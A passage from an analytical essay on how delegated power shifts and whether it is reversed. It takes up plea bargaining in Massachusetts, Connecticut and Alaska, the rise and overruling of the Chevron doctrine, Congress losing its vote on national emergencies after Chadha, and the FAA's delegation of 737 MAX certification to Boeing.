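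Fisher also argues, more boldly, that plea bargaining acquired a power of its own, so that reforms survived if they helped it and failed if they threatened it. He can show that prosecutors took part in creating probation. But another reform that helped, the 1866 law that let defendants testify, shows no sign of having been promoted for that purpose. (The law encouraged pleas because defendants with criminal records feared questions about their past if they testified and suspicion if they kept silent.) Elster warns against relying on a match between what survived and what was useful when nobody can point to the mechanism behind it. Fisher's account of people and their incentives is more convincing.

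A comparison with New York supports that account. In 1881 the state's legislature took away prosecutors' power to drop charges and gave it to judges alone. This was stricter than the Massachusetts law of 1852, yet the share of guilty pleas in New York City fell only slightly before rising to a new high. Fisher argues that New York's judges, by then facing a surge of civil suits themselves, dismissed charges whenever prosecutors asked. He infers their motive from their workload. If he is right, the reform worked in Massachusetts, where the judges who had to enforce it gained nothing from plea bargaining, but a similar one failed in New York, where bargaining saved judges time.

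### Busy courts and quiet courts

Heavy caseloads may not be the main reason for plea bargaining, although lawyers have usually said that courts are too busy to do without it. If caseloads were the main reason, quiet courts should try a larger share of their cases. Heumann (1975), in *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure*, tested this in Connecticut. He compared the three quietest of the state's nine Superior Courts, which averaged 34, 56 and 73 cases a year between 1880 and 1954, with the three busiest, which averaged 261, 278 and 332. Neither group tried many of its cases. The difference between them was very small, particularly after 1910, and the quiet courts often tried the smaller share.

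A quiet court may also have fewer judges and prosecutors, in which case its staff could be just as busy. Heumann's second test deals with this problem. In 1971 Connecticut moved many less serious felonies to its lower courts. The Superior Courts lost a large part of their work but kept the same number of judges (35) and prosecutors (31). In the three busiest courts, the caseload fell by about half:

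| Court | Cases, 1970–71 | Trials | Trial share | Cases, 1972–73 | Trials | Trial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 1,822 | 55 | 3.0% | 927 | 30 | 3.2% |
| New Haven | 955 | 43 | 4.5% | 482 | 23 | 4.8% |
| Fairfield | 889 | 42 | 4.7% | 441 | 21 | 4.8% |

These courts had half the cases and the same staff, so they could have tried twice the share of their cases, but they held about half as many trials. In Litchfield, a smaller court, the share of cases tried fell from 18.3 to 5.6 per cent even though the caseload had also fallen.

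The test has weaknesses, most of which Heumann points out. The remaining cases were more serious on average, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The judges also heard civil cases and may have spent the spare time on those. Two years may be too short for lawyers to change their habits, and the test covered only Connecticut.

Heumann's own explanation comes from interviews with 71 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Nearly all believed that most defendants were guilty, that many had no defence a jury would accept, and that a plea would earn a lighter sentence. Defendants in that position will plead guilty however much time the court has. Heumann does think caseload affects the terms of the plea. A prosecutor with too many cases may abandon the weak ones, offer larger sentence reductions or demand harsher sentences for people who insist on a trial.

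This is compatible with Fisher's history. Fisher thinks that heavy caseloads made prosecutors more eager to bargain in the 1840s, but he regards them as neither necessary nor sufficient, because even a part-time prosecutor with few cases gained by finishing early. Heumann's figures undermine the idea that trials are rare only because courts lack the capacity for more. They are weaker evidence that anyone's interest keeps trials rare. A prosecutor in a quiet court still gains a guaranteed conviction from a plea, but a guilty defendant with no defence may plead guilty even if nobody is protecting an interest in avoiding trials.

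### Alaska's ban

Alaska's attorney general, Avrum Gross, was able to stop plea bargaining without a new law because every state prosecutor worked for him. On 3 July 1975 he ordered them to make no more deals in cases filed from 15 August. They could not drop or reduce charges in exchange for a plea, and they could not ask a judge for a particular sentence. Exceptions required written approval from Gross or his deputy, who granted perhaps 50 in the first two years. Gross also told prosecutors to file only charges they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt, so that they would have less reason to bargain them down later.

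Trials increased after Alaska banned plea bargaining, but there was no flood of them, as lawyers and judges had expected. *Alaska's Ban on Plea Bargaining* (Rubinstein and White, 1979) drew on 3,586 case files from the years before and after the ban and 400 interviews in Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau. The number of felony charges that went to trial almost doubled in Anchorage, but only to 57, and rose from 72 to 90 in Fairbanks. The average felony case in Anchorage took 192 days in the year before the ban and 90 in the year after. Rubinstein and White do not credit the ban with this, since changes in how the courts scheduled cases were already reducing delays, but the ban did not reverse the trend.

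Most defendants went on pleading guilty with no promise of anything in return. Rubinstein and White think these defendants saw a trial as useless given the evidence against them, which agrees with what lawyers told Heumann. Sentences for violent crimes did not change, but minor property offenders and those with clean records got sentences 53 per cent longer than before. Sentences rose by 117 per cent for fraud and forgery and by 233 per cent for drug felonies.

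Prosecutors complied, although the ban meant more work and less certainty of winning. They had to obey Gross, but many also came to like the new system. Saying "We don't make deals" put them in a strong position when they did negotiate, and they no longer felt responsible for the sentence. One said, "My job is fun now, and I can sleep nights." Some judges were less willing to comply and began to agree sentences directly with defence lawyers, until the state's supreme court forbade it in 1977. City prosecutors, who did not answer to Gross, kept bargaining over misdemeanours. Private defence lawyers had to prepare more cases for trial, and some turned away clients who could not afford the higher fees.

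*Alaska's Plea Bargaining Ban Re-evaluated* (Carns and Kruse, 1991) found that trials had risen from 7 to 10 per cent of the felony cases that police referred to prosecutors, but were back at 7 per cent by 1984. Prosecutors still turned down about 30 per cent of cases at the outset, compared with 8 per cent before the ban, and still rarely recommended a specific sentence. But charge bargaining had returned, although the attorney general's office still prohibited it on paper. One lawyer compared the ban to a car salesman's line about having to ask the manager. The share of cases ending in a plea to a reduced charge fell from 24 to 18 per cent in the first year of the ban, but was back at 24 per cent by 1987.

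Carns and Kruse attribute the policy's decay to several causes. In 1980 a new attorney general gave prosecutors more room to reduce charges and let local offices approve their own exceptions. The same year, a new criminal code set sentences for repeat offenders and some serious first offences. A reduced charge could now save a defendant years in prison. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, the state had less money for prosecutions. Fairbanks, where the district attorney believed in the policy, kept to it more strictly than anywhere else.

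Neither evaluation describes a campaign to end the ban. The judges' private deals were a form of resistance, but the supreme court stopped them with one ruling. There was a switching cost, but it was far smaller than lawyers had predicted. A court administrator said that civil cases might take three or four months longer, and rising oil revenue helped to pay for the whole justice system until the mid-1980s. The will to enforce the ban disappeared. In the earlier condition for reversal, V had fallen, while D had never been large. Alaska is a small state with unusually centralised prosecution, so another state might have met more opposition.

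The ban had ended completely by the 1990s, according to an Anchorage Daily News (2013) article on a new attempt to limit plea bargains. The newspaper quoted a familiar prediction that if every case went to trial, the system "would absolutely grind to a halt".

### The case for bargaining

That prediction is the oldest defence of plea bargaining. In *Santobello v. New York* (1971), which Heumann quotes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that if every criminal charge led to a full trial, governments would need many times as many judges and courtrooms. The Court's arithmetic is sound, but ending most bargains in Alaska did not come close to sending every case to trial.

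A better argument for plea bargaining is that it gives both sides certainty. The defendant avoids the worst possible sentence, and the prosecutor avoids an acquittal. Fisher adds that it benefits the courts as a whole, because defendants facing overwhelming evidence tend to plead guilty. Juries therefore mostly see doubtful cases, in which the public is less likely to be sure that the verdict was wrong.

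Alaska's longer sentences also support the claim that bargaining brings leniency, at least for minor offenders. But the leniency of a deal depends on the sentence the defendant would otherwise have received. Some of the lawyers Heumann interviewed preferred to describe the difference as a penalty for going to trial rather than a reward for pleading guilty. In the invented example, an offer of four years looks generous if the fixed penalty is ten years, but it gives the defendant no reduction if the fixed penalty is four. A legislature can therefore make every plea offer look more lenient by raising the penalty after trial.

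### The fight over mandatory minimums

In the 1980s Congress set mandatory minimum sentences for many drug and gun crimes and created sentencing guidelines that limited judges' choices. Fisher compares modern guidelines to the old Massachusetts liquor laws because both let prosecutors control the sentence by choosing the charge. The Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005, but mandatory minimums still bind judges.

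The clearest organised defence in this history concerns those minimums. When the Senate was considering a bill to reduce them, the National Association of Assistant United States Attorneys, which represents career federal prosecutors, wrote to the attorney general, Eric Holder, to oppose it. In the letter, the association defended the minimums partly because they gave prosecutors leverage (Human Rights Watch, 2014). In These Times' *Do Federal Prosecutors Have a Vested Interest in Blocking Sentencing Reform?* reports that only 15 per cent of the nearly 650 federal prosecutors the association surveyed supported the bill.

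The association's president, Steven Cook, testified to the Senate against another bill the following year. In his *Written Statement*, Cook (2015) called mandatory minimums the "cornerstone to securing cooperation" from drug traffickers. In 2013, he said, 48.5 per cent of defendants facing a minimum escaped it by giving information. He also objected to shortening sentences that prisoners were already serving. Most of those cases had ended in plea agreements in which the government made concessions, he argued, so a later cut would deprive it of "the benefit of its bargain". In a letter to House members, the National Association of Assistant United States Attorneys (2016) declared its "strong and unequivocal opposition" to a similar bill. When senators reintroduced their bill, the association opposed it again, this time with the National Sheriffs' Association and four other groups, according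 to Reason's *Law Enforcement Groups Oppose Senate Sentencing Reform Bill, Again*.

The people who hold the power did this lobbying, and they openly valued the leverage. The evidence that they were protecting their own convenience is weaker. Cook argued that long sentences had reduced crime and that prosecutors needed insiders' testimony to break up drug organisations, and he may well have believed it. Threatening a defendant with a long sentence also does more for the public when it produces a witness than when it only avoids a trial, although the same minimum sentence can do both. Cook accepted one substantial cut, to the 25-year sentences that federal law added for a second gun offence.

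Prosecutors did not all take the same side, either. Holder backed reform. NAFUSA's *Sentencing Reform and Its Critics* (2014), from an association of former US attorneys, notes that many of its members had supported the Senate bill. Reform may have been easier for former prosecutors to accept because they no longer needed the leverage, but Holder was still running the department that used it. About 1,300 of some 5,600 federal prosecutors then belonged to the association that opposed him.

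Its resistance did not stop every change. The 2015 bill failed, but in 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, which shortened some mandatory minimums, including the repeated gun sentences that Cook had been willing to cut. Neither measure would have stopped prosecutors from making deals. Federal prosecutors were defending their leverage in plea negotiations, while prosecutors in Alaska, who had to give up most negotiation altogether, resisted less.

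## Two accidental shifts in American government: one reversed, one kept

Alaska's attorney general could forbid plea bargaining with a single order, but few who delegate authority can take it back so easily. Two US Supreme Court rulings in the 1980s moved power to the executive branch on matters far from the original disputes. *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a student's deportation, took away Congress's power to end a national emergency by its own vote. After *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about factory chimneys, judges began to accept government agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Court returned the power to interpret those laws to judges in 2024, but Congress still cannot end an emergency by its own vote.

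### A case about chimneys

Under the Clean Air Act, companies in heavily polluted areas needed a strict permit before they built or altered a "major stationary source". Congress had not said whether a source was a single chimney or a whole plant. Suppose a refinery wants a new boiler that will emit ten tonnes of pollution a year, and that it will cut ten tonnes elsewhere on the site. If each chimney is a source, the boiler needs a permit. The refinery can build it without one if the whole site counts as one source, because total emissions won't rise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Reagan chose to treat the whole plant as one source. Environmental groups sued and won in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against federal agencies. In June 1984 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and let the EPA's reading stand.

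Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia University, calls *Chevron* an accidental landmark. In *The Story of Chevron* (2014), he recounts that the justices thought they were deciding a dispute about air pollution. Justice Harry Blackmun's papers show that they were closely divided at first and that Justice John Paul Stevens's draft won them over. Nobody paid much attention to the part about how courts should review agencies' decisions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's papers, as reported by the broadcaster KTVZ, show that the Court very nearly declined to hear the case. Only six of the nine justices took part in the final vote. Michael McConnell was then a junior lawyer in the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government before the Supreme Court. In *Chevron Then and Now* (2023), he recalls that nobody there noticed a new doctrine.

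The doctrine came from two paragraphs of a 27-page opinion. Merrill (2021), in *Re-Reading Chevron*, finds those paragraphs oddly out of keeping with the rest. Stevens wrote that a court should first ask whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the court should enforce Congress's answer. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court should accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered it, even one the judges would not have chosen.

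Courts had deferred to agencies before, but less broadly. Lawson and Kam (2014), in *Making Law Out of Nothing at All*, conclude that judges had usually decided abstract questions about a law's meaning themselves and deferred mainly on how the law applied to particular facts, although the precedents conflicted. In August 1984 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, still worked this way. His case concerned nursing home residents who received no medical care there. If the law counted them as "inpatients", they could lose Medicare cover for their next hospital stay. The government asked the court to defer to its view that they were inpatients. Breyer cited *Chevron*, decided the word's meaning himself and ruled against the government.

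The D.C. Circuit took a different course a month later. The EPA wanted General Motors to recall every car in a class that broke emission limits, including cars past the five years or 50,000 miles that the law defined as their useful life. General Motors argued that the agency had no power over the older cars. Writing for eight judges, Patricia Wald relied on *Chevron* and asked only whether the EPA's reading was reasonable. Three dissenters treated the dispute as an ordinary legal question for the court. Four days later, Wald set out the two steps as a general method in a case about pensions. Lawson and Kam trace the doctrine to these two decisions and find that the Supreme Court later absorbed it from the lower courts without squarely deciding whether to adopt it.

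### How the accident grew

Government lawyers soon saw how useful the ruling could be. In *The Justice Department Is Driving a Vertical Split over Chevron*, Yeatman and Dynar quote Merrill, a deputy solicitor general in the doctrine's early years, as recalling that executive branch lawyers regarded it as a "godsend". Almost any law leaves some precise point open, so the government could argue for deference in almost any case. The Justice Department did so relentlessly, and Merrill joked to friends that he was the Deputy Solicitor General for Chevron.

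Nobody expected the ruling to matter, so the government's gain cannot explain why it was made. The gain does explain what the lawyers did afterwards. They did more than the cui bono objection predicts, because they enlarged their accidental gain before anyone seriously tried to take it away, which means that much of the shift's growth was planned.

The lawyers still needed judges to agree with them, and judges had their own reasons to do so. In *Step Zero after City of Arlington*, Merrill attributes much of the doctrine's appeal to its ease of use, since two simple questions could settle almost any dispute over an agency's reading. Judges therefore gained from losing authority, much as the hospital's doctors gained free evenings. Another reason, according to McConnell, is that the D.C. Circuit kept substituting its own policy choices for those of the agencies, and the Supreme Court tightened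 the rule to stop it. Antonin Scalia, who moved from the D.C. Circuit to the Supreme Court in 1986, championed the doctrine there.

The Chevron doctrine seems to have helped agencies win in court. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when judges applied the doctrine and about 54 per cent when they did not.

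The gap of more than 20 points may overstate the doctrine's effect. Judges chose when to apply it, and if they tended to refuse when an agency's reading was weak, agencies would have lost more of those cases anyway. The gap could also understate the effect, because an agency that expects deference may try bolder readings and lose some of them. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875, likewise warns of many obstacles to inferring the effect of deference from win rates.

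### Supporters who changed sides

Party interest does not explain well how the doctrine began. Wald, who wrote both founding opinions, was a liberal appointed by Jimmy Carter, and in the General Motors case she deferred to an agency that wanted to be stricter with a car maker. Conservatives did have an obvious reason to like deference in the 1980s, because Reagan's appointees ran the agencies and the D.C. Circuit often overruled them.

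Conservatives turned against the doctrine as agencies found more ambitious uses for it, an example of feedback working against an arrangement. McConnell, a former appeals judge appointed by George W. Bush, thinks the original ruling was sensible but objects that agencies came to use it to expand their missions. His examples include the ban on evictions during the Covid pandemic and the Obama administration's plan to cut emissions from power stations. In 2013 Scalia led a five-justice majority that let agencies interpret even the limits of their own authority. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented.

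Some critics turned against *Chevron* while in office. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a leading opinion extending the doctrine in 2005, but said in 2020 that he had been wrong. Neil Gorsuch was already a critic when he joined the Court in 2017. His mother, Anne Gorsuch, had run the EPA when it adopted the reading of "source" that the Court upheld in *Chevron*.

According to a Claremont Institute review of a later book by Merrill, the Supreme Court had used *Chevron* as its standard of review more than 100 times before it abruptly stopped in 2016. Lower courts kept using it. Yeatman and Dynar cite Isaiah McKinney of the Cato Institute, who found that appeals courts applied *Chevron*'s two steps in 84.5 per cent of the relevant cases over three years.

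The Justice Department seems to have quietly defended *Chevron* deference in this period. In six disputes that Yeatman and Dynar examined, its lawyers asked the lower courts for deference but played the request down or dropped it once the case reached the Supreme Court. In one dispute, about payments to hospitals for drugs, the government won in the D.C. Circuit because of deference, and the Solicitor General then told the justices that she did not think *Chevron* was necessary. The practice kept the doctrine in use in the lower courts and gave the justices fewer chances to overrule it. The disputes span the Trump and Biden administrations, which suggests that the lawyers were protecting an interest of the executive branch rather than of one party.

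Yeatman and Dynar work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supported the petition to overrule *Chevron*, and they leave open whether the government coordinated its arguments. A simpler explanation is that a lawyer facing sceptical justices will naturally lead with another argument, which Yeatman and Dynar concede may have been sound strategy. Whatever the motive, the doctrine lasted longer in the lower courts.

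### The judges take it back

The House of Representatives also passed bills to abolish the doctrine in 2016, 2017 and 2023, but none became law. In 2017 the Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, so the president would probably have signed the bill. But it never came to a vote in the Senate, where opponents could have filibustered it.

The Supreme Court needed only a suitable case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and a companion case, herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The Biden administration defended *Chevron*, but the Court overruled it on 28 June 2024. The vote was 6–2 in *Loper Bright*, from which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had recused herself, and 6–3 in the companion case, according to the American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*.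 Roberts relied on a 1946 law that requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Breyer had quoted the same words in the nursing-home case 40 years earlier.

The Court could reverse the shift without the agreement of the agencies or Congress. It also made the change less disruptive by leaving its earlier *Chevron* decisions in force, so companies and agencies did not have to reopen four decades of settled disputes.

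Critics deny that the judges were recovering what belonged to them. The American Constitution Society, a liberal legal group, blames "anti-regulatory interests" for turning opinion against the doctrine. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) quotes the complaint that the Court was centralising power in itself and would now make policy decisions as well as legal ones. The disagreement depends partly on what Congress intends when it leaves a law unclear. If it intends the agency to choose, a judge who imposes the best reading is taking the agency's authority. If Congress has merely failed to settle the question, the 1946 law leaves it to the judge. On the first view, the power never rightfully belonged to the courts, and *Loper Bright* would be a poor example of a delegator taking its authority back.

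The change has affected net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in 2016 and then, after a change of president, upheld most of their repeal in 2019. The government restored the rules in 2024. In January 2025 another appeals court cited *Loper Bright*, decided for itself what the law meant and struck them down.

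Agencies still win cases without *Chevron*, however. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule on gun-making kits 7–2 without relying on it. The Environmental Law Institute's *Agencies Can Still Win Environmental Cases* advises against viewing *Loper Bright* as a "kill switch" for deference. Judges can still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to decide.

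### How Congress lost its vote on emergencies

A declaration of national emergency gives an American president powers that Congress has written into many laws. By the 1970s, emergencies dating back to 1933 were still in force because nobody had ended them. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent this. A president could still declare an emergency alone but had to renew it every year. Congress could end it by a majority vote in both chambers, which the president could not veto.

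Jagdish Rai Chadha's case was about immigration, not emergencies. He was born in Kenya, came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge allowed him to remain, but the House cancelled that decision under a law that let either chamber do so. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto. In dissent, Justice Byron White warned that the ruling would undo similar powers in nearly 200 other provisions. Two weeks later the Court applied the ruling to powers that both chambers had to exercise together. The emergencies law gave Congress a power of this kind.

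In 1985 Congress rewrote that law so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives. Under the 1976 law, the president would have needed at least half of one chamber.

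This shift was less accidental than *Chevron*. The executive branch had long disliked these congressional vetoes, and the immigration service sided with Chadha in court, so lawyers for the House and Senate had to defend the law. Government lawyers were trying to weaken Congress's control in general, though they were not targeting its control over emergencies. White's dissent had also made clear how large the consequences would be.

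Congress had made little use of the power while it had it. It ended no emergencies between 1976 and 1983. The law also required both chambers to consider every emergency at least once every six months, but they ignored this requirement for four decades.

### The border emergency

Congress finally tried to end an emergency in 2019. President Trump had asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress had given him $1.375 billion for barriers. On 15 February he declared an emergency to spend more. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41 to do the same on 14 March, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both chambers passed another resolution that autumn, and he vetoed that too. The emergency lasted until President Biden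 ended it on his first day in office in January 2021.

Under the 1976 law, the first two votes would have been enough. Some Republicans may have voted against Trump only because they knew he would veto the resolution, so it might have failed if the vote had been decisive. But nine senators would have had to change sides for a tie.

The president could defend his power with little effort. A vendor fighting to keep its software in a public agency needs lawyers and lobbyists, whereas a president needs only a veto and the support of more than a third of one chamber. He can also veto any bill to change the rule itself, which then needs two-thirds of each chamber to become law. Two bills that would have limited the president's power failed before reaching that stage. The first, introduced by Senator Mike Lee in 2019, would have ended each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue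 it. A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. In December 2021 the House passed similar limits as part of a larger bill, which died in the Senate.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and taxed imports under a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. He put a 25 per cent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

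Party leaders in Congress made it harder for a reversal to reach the president. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the rest of that year's session would not count towards the deadline for a vote on the drug-trafficking emergencies. In October the Senate passed three resolutions to end emergencies used to justify the tariffs, with a few Republican votes, but the House did not take them up that year.

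Small businesses and twelve states went to court instead. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the 1977 law gives presidents no power to impose tariffs. Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have restrained the president. He added that dozens of emergencies under the law were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. Only Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps, with the other three justices in the majority reaching the same result by ordinary methods of reading a law.

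The switching cost was large, since the government had already collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed new tariffs under another law. That law caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days, so the president had lost a good deal of freedom. But the Court had not ended any emergencies, and Congress still needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one.

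### Whose consent a reversal needs

The executive branch gained from both shifts, and its lawyers defended both. Whether each shift was reversed depended on who could reverse it.

| Authority | Attempts through the courts | Attempts through Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unclear laws | The Supreme Court ended deference in 2024 | The House passed bills in 2016, 2017 and 2023, but none became law |
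| Emergency powers | The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs in 2026 but left the emergencies in force | Both chambers voted to end the border emergency in 2019, but the president vetoed it |

This comparison helps to separate the route, through Congress or the Supreme Court, from the kind of authority at stake. Congress failed to take back either the courts' authority or its own. The Supreme Court fully reversed the shift under *Chevron* and partly reversed the one in emergency powers, which had never belonged to judges. In both court cases, five justices were enough, and nobody who had gained from the shift had a vote.

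Changes in the Court's membership also mattered. Three of the six justices who overruled *Chevron* were Trump appointees who had joined since 2017. The doctrine would have survived if three of its supporters had held those seats. But the Court stopped relying on it before any of the three arrived, and Thomas changed his mind about it while already on the Court. New members can explain why a majority of the justices wanted the authority back, but not why a majority's wishes were enough at the Court and not in Congress, where majorities in both chambers wanted the border emergency to end.

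Party loyalty explains much of the failure in Congress. In March 2019, 41 of the 53 Republican senators voted to keep the emergency, more than the 34 Trump needed. But 41 votes were enough only because the threshold had changed, and they would have lost under the 1976 law. Justices are also freer than members of Congress to oppose a president, because they hold office for life. Gorsuch and Barrett, both Trump appointees, voted against his tariffs. So part of the difference between the two routes may come from judges' independence rather than the number of people who must agree.

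It is also unclear how much Congress wants the power back. Most emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, which many members favour, and leaving the decision to the president spares them an awkward vote. The long survival of these emergencies is therefore weak evidence that anyone is defending them. The border emergency is better evidence because both chambers tried to end it. By the time of the tariff ruling, Congress had succeeded in ending only the Covid emergency. President Biden signed the resolution ending it in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

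## Aircraft certification: a regulator that handed its checks to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that must approve every new airliner design, lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Manufacturers have no protection for this authority comparable to a president's power to veto an attempt to end his emergency powers. The law has long allowed the FAA to take the work back at any time and for any reason, but the agency kept handing over more. In October 2018, after years of lobbying by Boeing and its trade associations, Congress made the work harder to take back. Just over three weeks later, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in total.

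### From individual engineers to whole companies

The federal government has used private citizens to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing *designees*, private individuals who carry out checks on the government's behalf and who may work for the manufacturer. In the 1950s, when the industry was growing faster than the agency, the government extended the practice to companies that made small aircraft, engines and propellers. Repair stations also gained powers in the 1960s and 1970s. The FAA later described these arrangements as "piecemeal" and said they had developed "as needed" over half a century.

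In 2005 the FAA replaced its older delegation systems with a single one, the Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA now authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees acts as the FAA's representatives. Previously, a designated engineer dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the new system, an experienced company could choose its own representatives with little FAA involvement, and their communication with the agency's specialists went through company managers. This indirect contact was partly deliberate, because the specialists had been getting too many questions.

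The FAA's main reason for the change was a shortage of staff. Its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years. The agency also argued that manufacturers knew their products well, and that leaving routine approvals to them would free its own engineers for the matters most critical to safety. Of the 36 commenters on the proposal, 11 supported it and 14 opposed it. The supporters included the main manufacturers' associations. One of them, GAMA (2005), called the final rule a "win-win situation". The opponents included two unions that represent FAA staff. One commenter predicted that the agency would lose detailed technical oversight and that safety would eventually suffer.

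Each of these steps was a formal decision with a date and a published reason, so the FAA plainly meant to delegate work. But it did not mean to give up deciding whether aircraft were safe, and in 2005 it denied that the new system allowed any form of self-certification. The 737 MAX shows how far it moved from that intention. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA made this shift task by task as the project went on, which is close to an agentless drain, but the industry campaigned deliberately to widen delegation.

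### What Boeing wanted from Congress

Delegation gave Boeing faster and more predictable approvals, which mattered because it was competing with Airbus. In 2015 the head of its airliner division told Congress that the FAA took too long to approve things like seats and bathrooms, which the company's own engineers could assess.

The campaign began with a committee that the FAA set up in 2012, after Congress told the agency to work with the industry on certification. The committee, led jointly by Christine Thompson of Boeing and Ali Bahrami of the FAA, recommended "full utilization" of delegation. Bahrami had run the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. POGO's *Corrupted Oversight* recounts that he left in 2013 for the Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group that Boeing helps fund, and later returned to the FAA as its top safety official.

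The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on more than 50 interviews and drafts of the bill. From 2014, Boeing and its associations pressed congressional staff and the head of the FAA to delegate more of the agency's checks to manufacturers. Boeing's lobbyists also worked with an aide to Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, where the company builds most of its airliners. The aide became a Boeing lobbyist in 2019. Cantwell proposed an amendment that would automatically let companies approve anything of low or medium risk, and it passed without debate.

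The resulting law required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved manual, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The agency could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation had shown that safety required it. Before the law, FAA officials could keep a task simply because the system was important or they were worried about it.

Brian Morris, an FAA safety official, objected in 2015 that Congress was asking the agency "to wait till we find a hazard". One of the unions warned that in practice this would mean waiting until people had died. Federal law forbids the FAA to lobby Congress, so its officials could only offer technical comments, while Boeing's lobbyists could argue their case. This left the FAA much less able to defend its authority than Boeing was to expand its own.

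Like the government lawyers who made the most of *Chevron*, Boeing was widening a gain it already had, and it also made that gain harder to remove. It was not fighting off a reversal, since nobody was then trying to end delegation. Many politicians agreed with Boeing. Cantwell's office said the idea had support from both parties and from experts, and Peter DeFazio, a Democrat who later led the House investigation into the crashes, praised the changes when they passed. Bill Nelson, a senator who co-sponsored the law, said afterwards that he had not understood what it would do.

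### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A false reading also triggered MCAS on the Ethiopian flight.

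Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, where its effect was fairly mild. It then adapted the software for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. According to The New York Times, Boeing did not give the FAA a safety assessment of these late changes. In January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, the agency did its own detailed analysis of MCAS for the first time. Several of its certification engineers said they had never before seen a full picture of how the system worked (The Columbian, *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*).

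The FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to find out how this had happened. They found, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that the agency had too few people and heard too little from those it had delegated to. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers but later handed it to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, while the company had about 1,500 representatives acting for the FAA. Some of the 24 had been so little involved in the project that they may not have been able to judge whether the aircraft met the rules.

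Boeing's representatives often knew more than the FAA, but their information did not reach it. Company procedures restricted their contact with the agency's engineers. The House committee found several cases in which representatives raised a safety concern inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, since no rule required them to. Boeing also paid and supervised them. In a November 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of its representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

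Delegation was not the only cause. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old models. The rules required Boeing to show that the parts it had changed, and the parts those changes affected, were safe, but not to analyze how everything worked together. A larger FAA staff following the same rules might have missed the danger too. The FAA had already missed a danger in the Boeing 787, whose batteries caught fire in 2013. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing.

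### The case for delegation

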